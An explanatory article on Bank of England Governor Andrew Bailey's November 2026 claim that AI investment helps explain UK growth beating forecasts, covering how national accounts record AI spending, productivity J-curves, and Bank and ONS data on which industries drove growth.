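# Andrew Bailey's November 2026 claim that AI investment is already helping the UK economy

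## What did Bailey say about AI and the UK economy?

On 9 November 2026 Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, said in a lecture at the University of Zurich that investment in artificial intelligence (AI) was helping to explain why UK economic activity had held up better than expected. The Bank of England is the UK's central bank, which sets interest rates and guards against financial crises. Bailey named business services as one area where AI investment was supporting activity. These are services that firms sell mainly to other firms, such as consulting, legal work and advertising. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026), a news report from the evening of the lecture, he did not estimate how much had been invested or how much it had added to growth.

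This was very probably a prepared line rather than an off-the-cuff answer to a question. The Bank of England's *Speeches* list shows that the text of the speech, "Central Bank independence in today's world", was published at 17:25 London time. Bailey was due to start speaking five minutes later, according to SIAF's *Central Bank Independence in Today’s World* (2026), the event page of his hosts, the Swiss Institute of International Studies.

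The first report says AI investment helps explain the economy's resilience, with business services as one area where it does so. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), from the same evening, says AI investment is helping the economy hold up, "particularly in business services". The first wording leaves room for AI spending to matter across much of the economy, while the second suggests that the effect is mostly in business services. Both reports paraphrase Bailey, so it would be a mistake to rely too heavily on the exact wording of either. EconoTimes quotes him directly on whether AI shares are in a bubble, but not on growth.

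### What the words mean

Activity is the volume of goods and services that an economy produces. Statisticians usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP).

Economists use "investment" to mean spending on lasting assets that firms use to produce other things, not buying shares. AI investment is therefore spending on data centres, chips, software and other lasting assets used to build or run AI. A law firm that pays a monthly subscription for an AI research tool will usually record the fee as a running cost, so a firm can use AI heavily and record almost no AI investment. A company can also spend heavily on a data centre while its own staff hardly use AI.

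Some statisticians include computer programming and data processing in business services, while others count them separately. The difference matters here because those industries are the first places to look for AI spending. EconoTimes does not report which industries Bailey had in mind.

Bailey's phrase "better than expected" does not mean that the UK was booming, since an economy can beat a gloomy forecast and still grow slowly. The two reports don't specify whose expectations he meant, though a central banker would most naturally mean the Bank's own forecast. "Helping to explain" is also a modest phrase. If growth were half a percentage point above forecast, for example, Bailey's sentence would be true whether AI investment accounted for nearly all of that half point or only a twentieth of it. That makes the claim hard to refute and, without a number, not very informative.

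### A claim about the present and a hope for the future

Bailey made a second, broader statement about AI and growth in Zurich. He said that AI, robotics and digital technology could help many countries raise productivity faster and sustain a higher rate of growth. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker. Sustainable growth is the pace an economy can keep up without adding to inflation. EconoTimes presents Bailey's statement as a future possibility, and it is not specific to the UK or to AI.

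The statement about the present concerns spending. When a company builds a data centre, the builders, electricians and engineers it hires add to economic activity while they work, even if the models later run there turn out to be useless. The statement about the future concerns what people can produce once they have the technology and know how to use it. Either could be true without the other. A country could have an investment boom that never pays off, or it could build very little and gain a lot from tools developed abroad.

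The opening line of Investment Week's *BoE's Bailey* (2026), a trade-press report from the day after the lecture, omits much of this. According to the headline, AI investment is helping the UK economy, which is close to what EconoTimes reported. But the opening line attributes to Bailey the view that artificial intelligence "is already starting to benefit the UK economy". Without the word "investment", a reader would reasonably take this to mean that British firms are getting more done because they use AI. Bailey may well believe that some are, but neither EconoTimes report attributes that claim about current productivity to him.

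Bailey made a definite claim about AI investment in the UK and named a sector, business services, but as reported he gave no figures. The two EconoTimes reports contain nothing about adoption, meaning how many firms use AI and for what. His mention of business services could hint at adoption, since consultants and lawyers are obvious users of systems that read and write text, but those firms might equally be benefiting from advising clients on AI projects or doing the work on them. He was optimistic about what could happen to productivity but did not claim that UK productivity had already risen.

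Bailey was lecturing on central bank independence, so he had little reason to break down investment by industry. He may also have seen evidence that he did not set out in the speech, since the Bank regularly surveys firms and talks to many of them directly. As reported, the lecture offers a well-informed person's judgement without the evidence and reasoning behind it.

### Why a lecture on independence touched on AI

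Bailey, a career central banker, joined the Bank in 1985 after a research post at the London School of Economics. SIAF says his later jobs included head of international economic analysis, private secretary to the Governor, chief cashier and head of the unit that deals with failing banks. He became Governor in March 2020, according to a shorter SIAF notice (2026). He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally.

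The Bank has two main jobs, and a committee for each. The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets Bank Rate, the Bank's main interest rate, aiming to keep inflation at 2%. It uses the economic analysis and inflation projections in a quarterly report. The latest when Bailey spoke was the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. The Governor chairs both committees, but he has one of nine votes on interest rates, and his speeches do not commit his colleagues. The Zurich remark is therefore Bailey's own view of the economy, not a finding of the MPC.

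Independence means that elected politicians set the Bank's goals and the Bank decides how to meet them. In *Central bank independence* (2026), a speech at Columbia University in April, Bailey traced the modern form of independence to the high inflation of the 1970s and argued that the concept was incomplete and therefore easier to challenge. In September he gave another speech, *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), in London. The Bank's summary of it describes stable money and a resilient financial system as public goods, which central banks protect by keeping key decisions away from short-term politics while staying accountable. The Zurich speech was at least his third on the subject that year and, according to SIAF's abstract, would cover how independence fares in "the contemporary setting".

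In 2026 that setting included a run of supply shocks. A supply shock is an event that changes what an economy can produce or what production costs. An adverse one raises prices and lowers output. The standard example is a rise in oil and gas prices. Firms pass on some of their higher costs and households have less to spend on everything else, so inflation rises while activity weakens. Bailey said in Zurich that conflicts in Europe and the Middle East had produced shocks of this kind. Megan Greene, his colleague on the MPC, gave a speech in June called "Here we go again?" about the inflation risks of "the recent energy shock", and in October she spoke about "the latest supply shock".

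Shocks like these put a central bank in an awkward position. If it raises interest rates to hold inflation down, it puts more pressure on an already weakening economy. If it cuts rates to support activity, it risks letting inflation persist. Either choice will anger some people, and a government facing an election has good reason to prefer rate cuts. Bailey therefore argues, as EconoTimes reports it, that independence matters more when times are hard. On this view, a central bank draws its legitimacy from working for the public as a whole and being accountable to it.

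Bailey used AI in his argument in two ways. First, he contrasted it with harmful supply shocks such as war. War pushes prices up and output down, whereas a technology that lets people produce more with the same effort does the reverse, so he could present AI, digital technology and robotics as a favourable shift in supply. Second, he discussed AI in relation to the Bank's other job, financial stability, and warned that investors might be overestimating AI returns or expecting them too soon. This warning got much of the attention. Alencar (2026), in *Bailey warns AI may not ‘live up’ to market expectations*, described the whole address as focused on the threat of AI to financial stability, which is surprising given the lecture's title. The remark about UK activity fits more naturally with the supply argument, though strictly it fits neither, because spending on data centres does not yet improve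 what the economy can supply.

### How his wording changed over a year

A year earlier, Bailey had described growth from AI only as a possibility. At a press conference on 6 November 2025, after the Bank held interest rates, he said AI could be "the next big mover in terms of productivity", as Reuters' *BoE's Bailey* (2025) reported. He thought the returns to investors were uncertain but had little doubt about the technology's potential.

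Bailey discussed AI in a May 2026 speech about the slowdown in UK growth since the financial crisis. He gave the speech, *Can AI make Cutlery?*, at the Cutlers' Feast in Sheffield, the annual dinner of a company that once regulated the city's knife-making trades. The summary published with the text (Bailey, 2026) attributes the slowdown to the legacy of the crisis, to bad shocks such as Covid and wars, and increasingly to slower population growth. Bailey presented AI as a possible way out and thought it likely to be the next general purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, many industries can use but that often takes years to produce gains. He said the gains from AI might be slow and would depend on complementary innovation, the other inventions and changes that make a new technology useful. He also said the effects on jobs were uncertain, which made investment in skills essential.

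Bailey noted that new AI models now last only three or four months before the next release, but that pace is little guide to when the benefits will show up in economic data. It was an open question how quickly AI would "arrive in the productivity numbers", according to *BoE's Bailey says AI productivity boost may take time to emerge* (Bruce, 2026).

On 16 October, Central Banking's *Little evidence of second-round inflation in UK* (2026) reported remarks that Bailey had made around the time of the autumn meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Second-round inflation happens when an initial jump in prices, say of energy, leads workers to seek higher pay and firms to raise other prices in turn. The newsdesk also summarised Bailey as saying that the economy was more resilient than expected, "amid signs of AI investment". The newsdesk's word "amid" leaves it unclear whether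 the investment caused the resilience. But both halves of the Zurich claim had already appeared more than three weeks earlier, before the MPC's November forecasts came out.

In Zurich, Bailey connected the two points, saying that AI investment helps explain the economy's resilience. This probably wasn't a change of mind from his Sheffield speech in May. The open question then was about productivity, and in November he was still cautious about it, repeating that electricity took a long time to deliver its benefits. Over the autumn he added a separate and less demanding claim, that the spending was already helping while the productivity gains were still to come.

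Nine days later, on 18 November, Bailey discussed growth again in *The UK's regional growth* (Bailey, 2026), a speech to the Institute of Economic Development's conference about "unlocking the economy's full potential". Neither the title nor the Bank's one-line description of the event mentions AI, but that is too little evidence to tell whether he repeated the claim or dropped it.

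## How can AI investment raise a country's output?

AI investment can raise output in three ways. Building data centres and writing software counts as output. UK firms can also earn money by selling services to companies that build AI or want to use it. Once the systems are running, the people who use them may get more done in an hour.

### Spending on data centres and equipment

Economists often start from an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

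GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Consumption is what households buy, investment here includes new housing as well as business assets, and exports are what foreigners buy. Each kind of spending includes things made abroad, so statisticians subtract imports to measure what the country itself produced.

Imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated, but a £7bn delivery of foreign servers doesn't lower GDP because it also counts as £7bn of investment. The two entries cancel out, so GDP is the same as if the servers had never arrived.

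The figures in this example are invented. An economy produces £3,000bn a year, roughly as much as the UK's. Companies spend £10bn on data centres they would not otherwise have built, including £7bn on equipment from abroad. Investment rises by £10bn and imports by £7bn, so GDP rises directly by £3bn, or 0.1%. That £3bn is the value of work done in the country by builders, electricians, engineers and others. Dividing the full £10bn by the size of the economy would give 0.33%, more than three times the direct rise in GDP.

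Figures that ignore imports can overstate how much AI investment adds to a country's output. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) examines US spending on information-processing equipment and software, a category that includes AI servers along with much else. In the first quarter of 2025, this spending added more than 1 percentage point to annualised GDP growth before imports were subtracted, and almost 0.3 points afterwards. The net figures for the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. Over the nine months, the net contribution was about a fifth of US growth, still a large share for spending worth about 4% of GDP. The paper also quotes the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who attributed 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of that year to the same two items. The two estimates can both be right because Furman's covers everything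 Americans bought, including imports, rather than only what the US produced.

The US is home to Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, yet it imports much of its AI hardware because Asian factories make most of the chips and countries such as Mexico assemble many of the servers. I see no similar advantage for the UK, so it is unlikely to keep a larger share of its hardware spending at home than the US does.

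Growth depends on the change in spending from one year to the next, and a high level of spending is not enough. The same invented economy shows this, if everything else in it stays the same:

| Year | Data-centre spending | Imported equipment | Amount added to GDP | Effect on that year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10bn | £7bn | £3bn | +0.1 points |
| 2 | £10bn | £7bn | £3bn | None |
| 3 | £5bn | £3.5bn | £1.5bn | −0.05 points |

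If construction continues at the same level in the second year, GDP is still £3bn higher than it would have been without it. But GDP was also £3bn higher the year before, so the data centres add nothing to growth. To add another 0.1 points each year, companies would have to spend £20bn in the second year and £30bn in the third. If spending falls to £5bn, it reduces growth, even though the country is still building data centres.

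The £3bn is only the direct effect. Builders spend their wages, which creates more work for other people. But if the electricians would otherwise have been wiring hospitals, some of the gain comes at the expense of other projects. How much depends on spare capacity, which Bank of England staff put at around 1% of what the UK economy could sustainably produce. That leaves some room to expand, though a country with spare capacity can still be short of people who can install high-voltage equipment. Stronger activity can also lead to higher interest rates, which discourage other spending. The MPC gave stronger-than-expected activity as one reason for raising Bank Rate in November.

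### Selling services to AI builders and users

Suppose a British bank pays a British consultancy £1m to get an AI system working. The consultancy's sales go up by £1m, but GDP may not rise. Statisticians calculate GDP from each firm's value added, which is the value of what it produces minus the goods and services it buys in. If the bank treats the fee as a running cost and earns no more than before, its value added falls by £1m, which cancels out the consultancy's gain. If the consultancy has written software that the bank will use for years, the fee counts as investment and GDP rises by £1m. GDP also rises by £1m if the client is a bank in Frankfurt, because the work is then an export.

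This matters for Bailey's claim because he named business services, whose customers are mostly other firms. Rapid growth among consultants and programmers is good evidence that customers are paying for AI work. But GDP may have risen by less than that growth, because part of it may be a cost to banks, shops and manufacturers that have not yet earned any return.

A UK household that pays £20 a month for an American chatbot adds £20 to consumption and £20 to imports, so UK GDP does not change. UK GDP rises when a foreign customer buys from Britain, for example when a German company rents computing power in a data centre near London.

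A data centre can keep earning income long after it is built. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that a modern rack of AI chips costs about $4.5m to install, including its share of the building, and about $0.2m a year to run. The big cloud companies quoted between $6.6m and $10.1m a year to rent an equivalent rack. At those prices, a rack in constant use pays for itself within a year. The researchers conclude that income from new US data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them did.

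I would treat that conclusion with some caution, particularly for the UK. Large customers negotiate discounts from the quoted prices, and older chips earn less as better ones come out. Nobody has data on how much of AI services other firms buy as a running cost, so the conclusion also relies on the assumption that most go to households, governments, foreign customers and research projects, where they count directly towards GDP. If a data centre in the UK has an American owner, its profits are part of UK GDP but belong to people elsewhere.

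Even so, industry-level figures suggest that service income was already substantial in the US. Using such figures, Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology industries added about 0.5 percentage points to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. More than half of the second-quarter figure came from computer systems design and related services. These industries also do plenty of work unrelated to AI, so the figures are better read as an upper limit on AI's contribution. The Bank of England similarly thinks that AI's contribution in the UK so far has come from developing and deploying the technology rather than from wider gains among the firms that adopt it.

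### What the national accounts record

In *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (August 2026), the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) explained how it records this spending. It splits a data centre into a building, computer equipment, other machinery and software, and records each with similar assets from the rest of the economy. AI models count as software.

| Spending | How statisticians record it | Direct effect on UK GDP |
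|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building, wiring and cooling | Investment in buildings | Positive, less any imported materials |
| Servers and network equipment | Investment in computer equipment | About zero if imported |
| AI software on a licence of more than a year | Investment in software | Positive if a UK firm made it |
| AI software that a firm writes for itself | Investment in software | Positive, roughly what it cost to write |
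| A firm's AI subscription of a year or less | Running cost | None |
| A household's AI subscription | Consumption | None if the provider is abroad |

Under the one-year rule, if two law firms used the same British AI tool in the same way, a firm with a three-year licence would be investing but a firm with a monthly subscription would not. The servers behind the subscription would still count as investment by their owner, in the accounts of the country where they are located.

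Software that a firm writes for its own use has no price, so statisticians value it at what it cost to produce. They value purchased software at its market price, according to the IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. If a bank's engineers spend £5m on a system that will save £50m, the accounts show £5m of investment. The rest of the system's value appears only later, as higher profits or lower prices, and the figures don't link it to the original project.

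The UK's national accounts leave out some spending that most managers would call investment. The ONS does not yet count data as an asset, although it should under the latest international standard, and the accounts do not treat staff training as investment. *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, does include skills and training in its estimates for the European Union. It takes official spending totals and estimates what share of each is for AI, using patents, university courses and workforce statistics. Its totals are therefore not comparable with totals for servers and software.

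Other spending is in the accounts but hard to find. The ONS assigns a business to an industry by its main activity, so if a property company owns a data centre, the investment appears under real estate. One company may own the building while another owns the servers inside, which splits the site's investment between two industries. A firm that runs a data centre for its own use sells no data-centre services, so the benefit appears as lower costs in its existing business. The timing can also differ, because construction figures record work as builders do it, while investment figures record the owner's payments.

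The ONS says it cannot separate data centres from the rest of the economy, either as investment or as output. The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025* explains that an older measure of digital infrastructure covered only structures in the telecoms industry, so it missed the servers and AI models. The ONS now also covers data processing and hosting, and it is developing separate accounts for AI. Until those exist, anyone estimating AI's part in UK growth has to use figures for industries or assets that also include other things.

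### Producing more in each hour

To study the gains from using AI, economists turn from spending to production. Growth accounting divides the growth of labour productivity into two parts:

Labour productivity growth = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked) + growth in total factor productivity

Capital here means all the buildings, machines and software that people work with. Its share of income is the part of national income that goes to the owners of those assets instead of to workers. The formula uses that share to measure how much capital matters to production. If owners receive 30% of income, and that income reflects what their assets contribute, 1% more capital should raise output by about 0.3%. Total factor productivity is everything else, such as better methods or better-organised firms.

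If the same £3,000bn economy has capital worth £9,000bn, the owners of that capital receive 30% of income, and hours worked do not change, the £10bn of data centres increases capital per hour by 0.11%. Multiplying that by the owners' 30% share gives a rise in productivity of about 0.03%, or £1bn of extra output a year. The imported servers added nothing to GDP when they arrived, but they count in full here because people can produce more with them wherever they were made.

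Now suppose that firms also learn to use AI well enough to raise total factor productivity by 0.2%, a figure invented for illustration. That is worth another £6bn a year, compared with £1bn from the equipment alone, and labour productivity rises by 0.23% in all. Servers should count for more than buildings in this calculation, since a machine that lasts five years has to earn back its cost faster than a building that lasts fifty. That could double or triple the £1bn, but a large gain would still have to come mostly from what people do with the technology.

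Economists can't observe total factor productivity directly, so they calculate it as the growth left after accounting for capital and hours. It rises when a law firm gets more work done with an AI subscription, because the firm owns no extra capital. It also rises when a recovering economy gives underused staff more to do, or when statisticians miss some of the capital that firms are using.

### Why the gains can lag the spending

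AI is usually compared to electricity, and Bailey made that comparison in Zurich. Public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. Factories at that time typically had one large steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many of the first owners to switch to electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but changed little about how the work was done.

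The larger gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under a shaft. They could also use lighter, single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. To get these gains, owners had to design new factories and learn how to run them, but few wanted to scrap an old factory that still worked. American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations.

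Some new technologies need a great deal of other investment before they pay off, much of it intangible, such as training, new procedures and reorganised departments. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, name steam power and electrification among them. They argue that the need for this investment delays the gains and can also make measured productivity look worse than it really is at first and better than it really is later.

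A hypothetical firm has 100 staff and produces £10m a year. It takes five people off their normal work for a year to reorganise the business around AI. Output falls to £9.5m while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The reorganisation is valuable, but it is not for sale and the accounts leave it out. The following year, all 100 staff do their normal work and produce £11m, so measured productivity rises by almost 16%. This overstates the improvement, partly because the starting figure was artificially low and partly because some of the extra output is the return on an unrecorded investment. On a graph, the fall and subsequent rise in measured productivity look roughly like a letter J.

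Official figures can understate productivity substantially when they miss hidden investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) adjusted US figures for the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. By the end of 2017, their adjusted measure of total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official level. Their earlier working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so official figures had understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year in between. The gap was still widening decades after computers entered offices, and measured growth had not yet overtaken true growth overall. For AI itself, the working paper found small but growing effects, years before most firms had used a chatbot.

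I think the J-curve convincingly explains how productivity gains can be hidden, but it is not much help in predicting them. One would expect poor productivity figures both in the early years of a technology as important as electricity and from a technology that turns out to be a disappointment. Evidence that firms are retraining staff and changing how they work would favour the first explanation, but it would not settle the question, because firms have reorganised around bad ideas before.

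AI may well raise output faster than electricity did. An office worker can start using a new model on the day it comes out, over an existing internet connection, without anyone having to rebuild a factory. But a law firm that drafts contracts in half the time still has to decide how to check them, what to charge and how to train junior lawyers who no longer do the drafting. Firms have to answer those questions even as models improve, and the answers may take years to spread from one firm to another.

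### A higher level or a faster rate

Suppose productivity would grow by 1% a year without AI, and AI makes workers 3% more productive in total, spread over six years. Productivity then grows by about 1.5% a year for six years before returning to 1%. Output stays 3% higher than it would have been, which is worth £90bn a year in a £3,000bn economy. That would be a very good result, but it would raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate.

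If growth instead stayed at 1.5% permanently, output after 20 years would be about 10% higher than without AI, and the gap would keep widening. Buying more equipment cannot sustain faster growth by itself. If companies spend £10bn a year on servers that last five years, they own £50bn of servers after five years, and each year's purchases then only replace the servers that wear out. Permanently faster growth needs continuing improvements, which AI might provide by speeding up research.

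The two cases look the same in the statistics for the first six years. Bailey said in Zurich that he hoped new technology could help countries sustain faster growth, but even several years of good productivity figures would not show that it had.

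## Does AI investment explain why the UK did better than forecast?

AI investment explains part of it, probably less than half. A rough calculation from the Bank of England's estimate suggests that AI-related work accounted for between a quarter and two-fifths of the gap between forecast and outcome. Stronger demand from abroad and continued household spending probably explain some of the rest.

### How large the surprise was

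In February 2026, before conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices, the Bank cut its forecast for UK growth that year from 1.2% to 0.9%, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Bank of England cuts UK growth outlook to 0.9 per cent*. By July, energy was much more expensive and the Bank expected growth to almost stop over the summer, but growth sped up.

| Period | Bank forecast | Later figure | Gap in percentage points |
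|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | 0.3% (July) | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| July to September 2026 | 0.1% (July) | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 2026 as a whole | 0.9% (February) | 1.6% (November forecast) | 0.7 |
| 2026 as a whole | 1.1% (July) | 1.6% (November forecast) | 0.5 |
| Year to the last quarter of 2026 | 1.2% (July) | 2.2% (November forecast) | 1.0 |

The Bank of England's November forecast for the year to the last quarter is also more than a percentage point above the scenarios it published in April, soon after the conflict began.

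Growth in the second and third quarters beat the forecasts by a total of 0.8 percentage points. In an economy that produces about £3,000bn a year, that is roughly £6bn of extra output a quarter. The remaining 0.2 points of the gap in the last row come from a better forecast for the final quarter, which may not come true.

When Bailey spoke on 9 November, the third-quarter growth figure of 0.7% was still the Bank's own estimate. The ONS (2026) published its first official estimate three days later, and it was also 0.7%. Euronews' *UK economy grows 0.7% in third quarter as AI demand lifts output* (2026) reported that this was in line with expectations. Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026) reported a comment from Stuart Morrison of the British Chambers of Commerce, a business group, that this was the first time since the recovery from the pandemic that GDP had grown by at least 0.5% for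 three quarters in a row.

### The Bank's figure of just under a fifth

Bailey gave no number in Zurich, but the Bank had published one four days earlier. According to its November Monetary Policy Report, "novel AI-related activity" accounted for just under a fifth of GDP growth since the start of 2026.

To get this figure, Bank staff added up the output of three service industries where AI work is likely to appear. These are publishing (which includes firms that develop AI agents and other software), computer programming and consultancy, and information services (which includes data processing and data centres). All three had been growing long before the current AI boom, so the staff subtracted their long-run trend and attributed the rest to AI.

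The share of growth attributed to AI depends heavily on the choice of trend. Suppose, with invented figures, that these industries make up 6% of the economy and grow by 4% while GDP grows by 1%. They contribute 0.24 percentage points, or about a quarter of all growth. If they would normally have grown by 1.5%, the part attributed to AI is 0.15 points, or 15% of growth. If they would normally have grown by 0.5%, it is 0.21 points, or 21%.

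The Bank's figure measures the output of AI-related services, not the AI investment that Bailey spoke about. It includes an IT consultant's fee for advising a firm on AI models, even if the firm treats the fee as a running cost. It leaves out an electrician's wages for wiring a data centre, because that work counts as construction. The three industries it covers also publish novels and maintain payroll systems, but they exclude lawyers and management consultants who work on AI projects. As with any sales between firms, some of the suppliers' growth may be a cost to customers who have not yet earned anything from what they bought.

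Just under a fifth is also AI's share of total growth, whereas Bailey was explaining why growth beat expectations. GDP grew by 1.2% over the second and third quarters. Just under a fifth of that is a little over 0.2 points, or slightly more than a quarter of the 0.8 points by which growth beat the forecast. For the year to the last quarter, the same share of 2.2% growth is about 0.4 points, or two-fifths of the one-point gap with July's forecast. Both calculations assume that AI's share of growth is steady and that the Bank had forecast none of this extra activity. AI would explain less of the surprise if the Bank had expected some AI growth, and more if programmers and consultants spent their higher earnings in the UK and created work for others.

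The report supports Bailey's remark about business services much more strongly. Business-to-business services, a broad group that includes information and communication, contributed about 0.4 of the 0.5 percentage points of growth in the second quarter and 0.6 of the 0.7 points in the three months to August. They supplied at least four-fifths of growth in both periods, but the Bank attributes less than a quarter of that amount to new AI activity.

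The US estimate by Carpinelli and colleagues was also about a fifth of growth, but the similarity is mostly a coincidence because they measured spending on equipment and software, net of imports, and did not adjust for trend. Their separate estimate for technology industries, 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of annualised growth in the first half of 2025, is closer to what the Bank measured.

On the same annualised basis, the Bank's share would be worth between 0.4 and 0.5 points in the UK, after removing the trend. It would be surprising if AI were helping the UK almost as much as it is helping the US, where most of the big AI companies are based. The US figures are from a year earlier, so the boom may have grown since then. But the Bank's proxy may also include a lot of ordinary software and cloud work.

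### Which industries grew

The best evidence for an AI effect comes from computer programming, consultancy and related activities. Output in this industry rose by 4.4% in the third quarter, its fastest growth in three years, according to Grant Fitzner, the ONS's chief economist. The ONS describes the industry as the largest driver of GDP growth across 2026, and has evidence that many of the businesses with the biggest increases in turnover do work related to AI and cloud computing.

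The ONS adds that the way it collects data makes the exact effect hard to measure. Cloud computing is a particular problem because a retailer that moves its stock system from its own servers to rented ones creates work for programmers, whether or not it uses any AI.

Other industries grew quickly for reasons that have little to do with AI. Rental and leasing rose by 6.6% in the third quarter, which helped make administrative and support services one of the largest contributors to growth. Fitzner mentioned car leasing, along with accountancy, employment agencies and car dealerships. In the first quarter, the largest contributions came from professional, scientific and technical services and from wholesale and retail, according to *uk national accounts 1st quarter 2026* by the MTA, a trade body for manufacturing technology firms. These are broad groups of industries, so computer programming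 could still be the single industry that contributed most to growth over the year.

Growth was also fairly widespread. Eleven of the 14 main service groups expanded in the third quarter, as did eight of the 13 manufacturing groups. Output of computer, electronic and optical products rose by 4.6%, the largest contribution within manufacturing. That could reflect demand for AI hardware, though the category also includes instruments and other electronics.

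Construction data do not support the idea of a data-centre boom large enough to move the whole economy. Construction output fell by 0.7% in the third quarter, and new building work fell by 1.6%. The main reason was a 4.7% fall in new private housing, so data-centre building may well have grown despite the overall decline. But construction as a whole reduced GDP growth in the quarter when the forecast miss was largest.

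### What happened to investment

The Bank's forecasts for different kinds of spending may also show where the surprise came from. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes household consumption is 60% of GDP, business investment 10%, government spending 25%, and exports and imports 30% each.

| Growth in 2026 | July forecast | November forecast | Approximate effect on GDP growth, in points |
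|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 1.0% | 1.2% | +0.1 |
| Business investment | −1.5% | 4.3% | +0.6 |
| Government spending | 3.5% | 2.9% | −0.15 |
| Exports | 2.4% | 3.6% | +0.35 |
| Imports | 2.3% | 2.8% | −0.15 |
| GDP | 1.1% | 1.6% | +0.5 |

The parts add up to more than the total because the table leaves out stocks and some smaller items. In July the Bank expected business investment to shrink over the year, but by November it expected solid growth. On these figures, business investment alone could account for the whole improvement in the GDP forecast, before allowing for imported equipment.

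However, much of that change came from revisions to earlier figures. According to the MTA, official figures in August showed business investment growing by 0.9% in the first quarter and 1.7% in the second. The ONS later revised these to about 3% and 1.8%. According to Financial News' *UK business investment rises 0.4% in third quarter, slowing from 1.8%* (2026), the ONS attributed the first-quarter revision to intellectual property products, which include software and databases as well as research and mineral exploration. Together, revisions to several quarters raised estimated business investment growth over the year to the second quarter from 0.8% to 5.2%.

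The extra investment the ONS found supports the view that firms were spending more on AI software, but it does little to explain why GDP beat the forecast. The ONS estimated first-quarter GDP growth at 0.6% both before and after it found the extra investment, because it also lowered its estimates of other parts of GDP.

The timing doesn't fit well either. Business investment rose by 1.8% in the second quarter, which would add about 0.2 points to GDP growth before subtracting imports. Buildings and structures contributed most to the rise. These could include data centres, but the Bank also says that utility companies account for part of the recent strength in investment. In the third quarter, business investment rose by only 0.4%, when the Bank had expected about 1%. That rise would add about 0.04 points to GDP growth, in a quarter when GDP beat the July forecast by 0.6 points.

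Total fixed investment, which also includes housing and the public sector, rose by 1.7% in the third quarter. Public bodies probably accounted for much of the increase, because business investment rose only slightly and housebuilding fell. The ONS says the increase came mainly from transport equipment and other machinery.

This conclusion could change because the third-quarter investment figure is provisional. Only 62.6% of firms had responded to the main survey, and large projects tend to appear in late returns. The ONS therefore added £2.8bn to allow for missing spending, far more than the reported growth of 0.4%, or about £0.3bn. The ONS first estimated that business investment fell by 0.3% in the third quarter of 2025, then revised this to a rise of 1.5% when more data arrived. A similar revision this December would make the investment explanation considerably more plausible.

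### Computers, imports and announced projects

Business investment in information technology and other machinery grew by 5.6% over the four quarters to early 2026, compared with 2.0% for business investment as a whole. MTA's *uk business investment 1st quarter 2026* puts this category at 26.8% of the total, its highest share in three years, and suggests that AI infrastructure was probably one reason. The category includes machine tools as well as servers, so the figures don't show how much of the investment was in AI.

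The amount of equipment the UK owns shows less sign of a boom. The stock of machinery and equipment grew by 0.8% in 2025, the slowest rate since 2021, according to Financial News' *UK machinery and equipment stock growth slows to 0.8%, slowest since 2021* (2026). Firms can spend more on new machines without adding much to the stock if old ones are wearing out or becoming obsolete, which happens quickly with computers. Still, any large equipment boom must have started after 2025.

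Goods imports rose by 1.6% in the third quarter, mainly because of chemicals and of machinery and transport equipment. The rise in machinery and transport equipment is only weak evidence that companies were importing servers, because the category also includes cars and aircraft. Even if they were, imported servers add nothing directly to GDP.

The huge sums that technology companies announce are a poor guide to how much AI investment adds to UK growth. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft announced that it would spend $30bn in the UK between 2025 and 2028. Only about half of that was capital spending, and the rest was for running its operations. Spread evenly over the four years, the $15bn of capital spending is a little under £3bn a year, or 0.1% of GDP, and much of it would go on foreign chips.

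The amounts already spent are smaller. The Next Web reported that UK investment in digital infrastructure, including telecoms networks, came to £11.2bn in 2025. That is about 0.4% of GDP, so even a 25% increase in one year would add only 0.1 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. The figure excludes data centres owned by property companies, but those companies would need to have spent a great deal to explain why the UK beat the forecast by 0.8 points.

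### Rival explanations

Household spending rose by 0.6% in the third quarter, more than the 0.4% the Bank had expected. Since household spending makes up about 60% of GDP, the rise added more than 0.3 percentage points to growth, far more than business investment did.

Families paid for some of this by saving less. The Bank expects the saving ratio, the share of household income that people save, to fall by a little over 2 percentage points during 2026. In a survey for the Bank in August and September, people who had raised their spending said they had mostly done so by saving less or using existing savings.

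Lower saving helps explain why the economy kept growing as prices rose. Household spending accounts for a large part of that growth, but it explains little of the forecast error because the Bank had already expected households to spend more in 2026. Between July and November, the Bank raised its forecast for consumption growth by only 0.2 percentage points, which adds about 0.1 points to GDP growth.

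**Government spending** grew, but by less than the Bank had expected. In November the Bank cut its forecast for government spending growth in 2026 from 3.5% to 2.9%. Government borrowing fell from 5.4% of GDP in the second quarter of 2025 to 4.1% a year later, and the Bank thinks tighter budgets were holding the economy back. Public spending supported growth more between 2022 and 2025 than in 2026, when most growth came from private firms.

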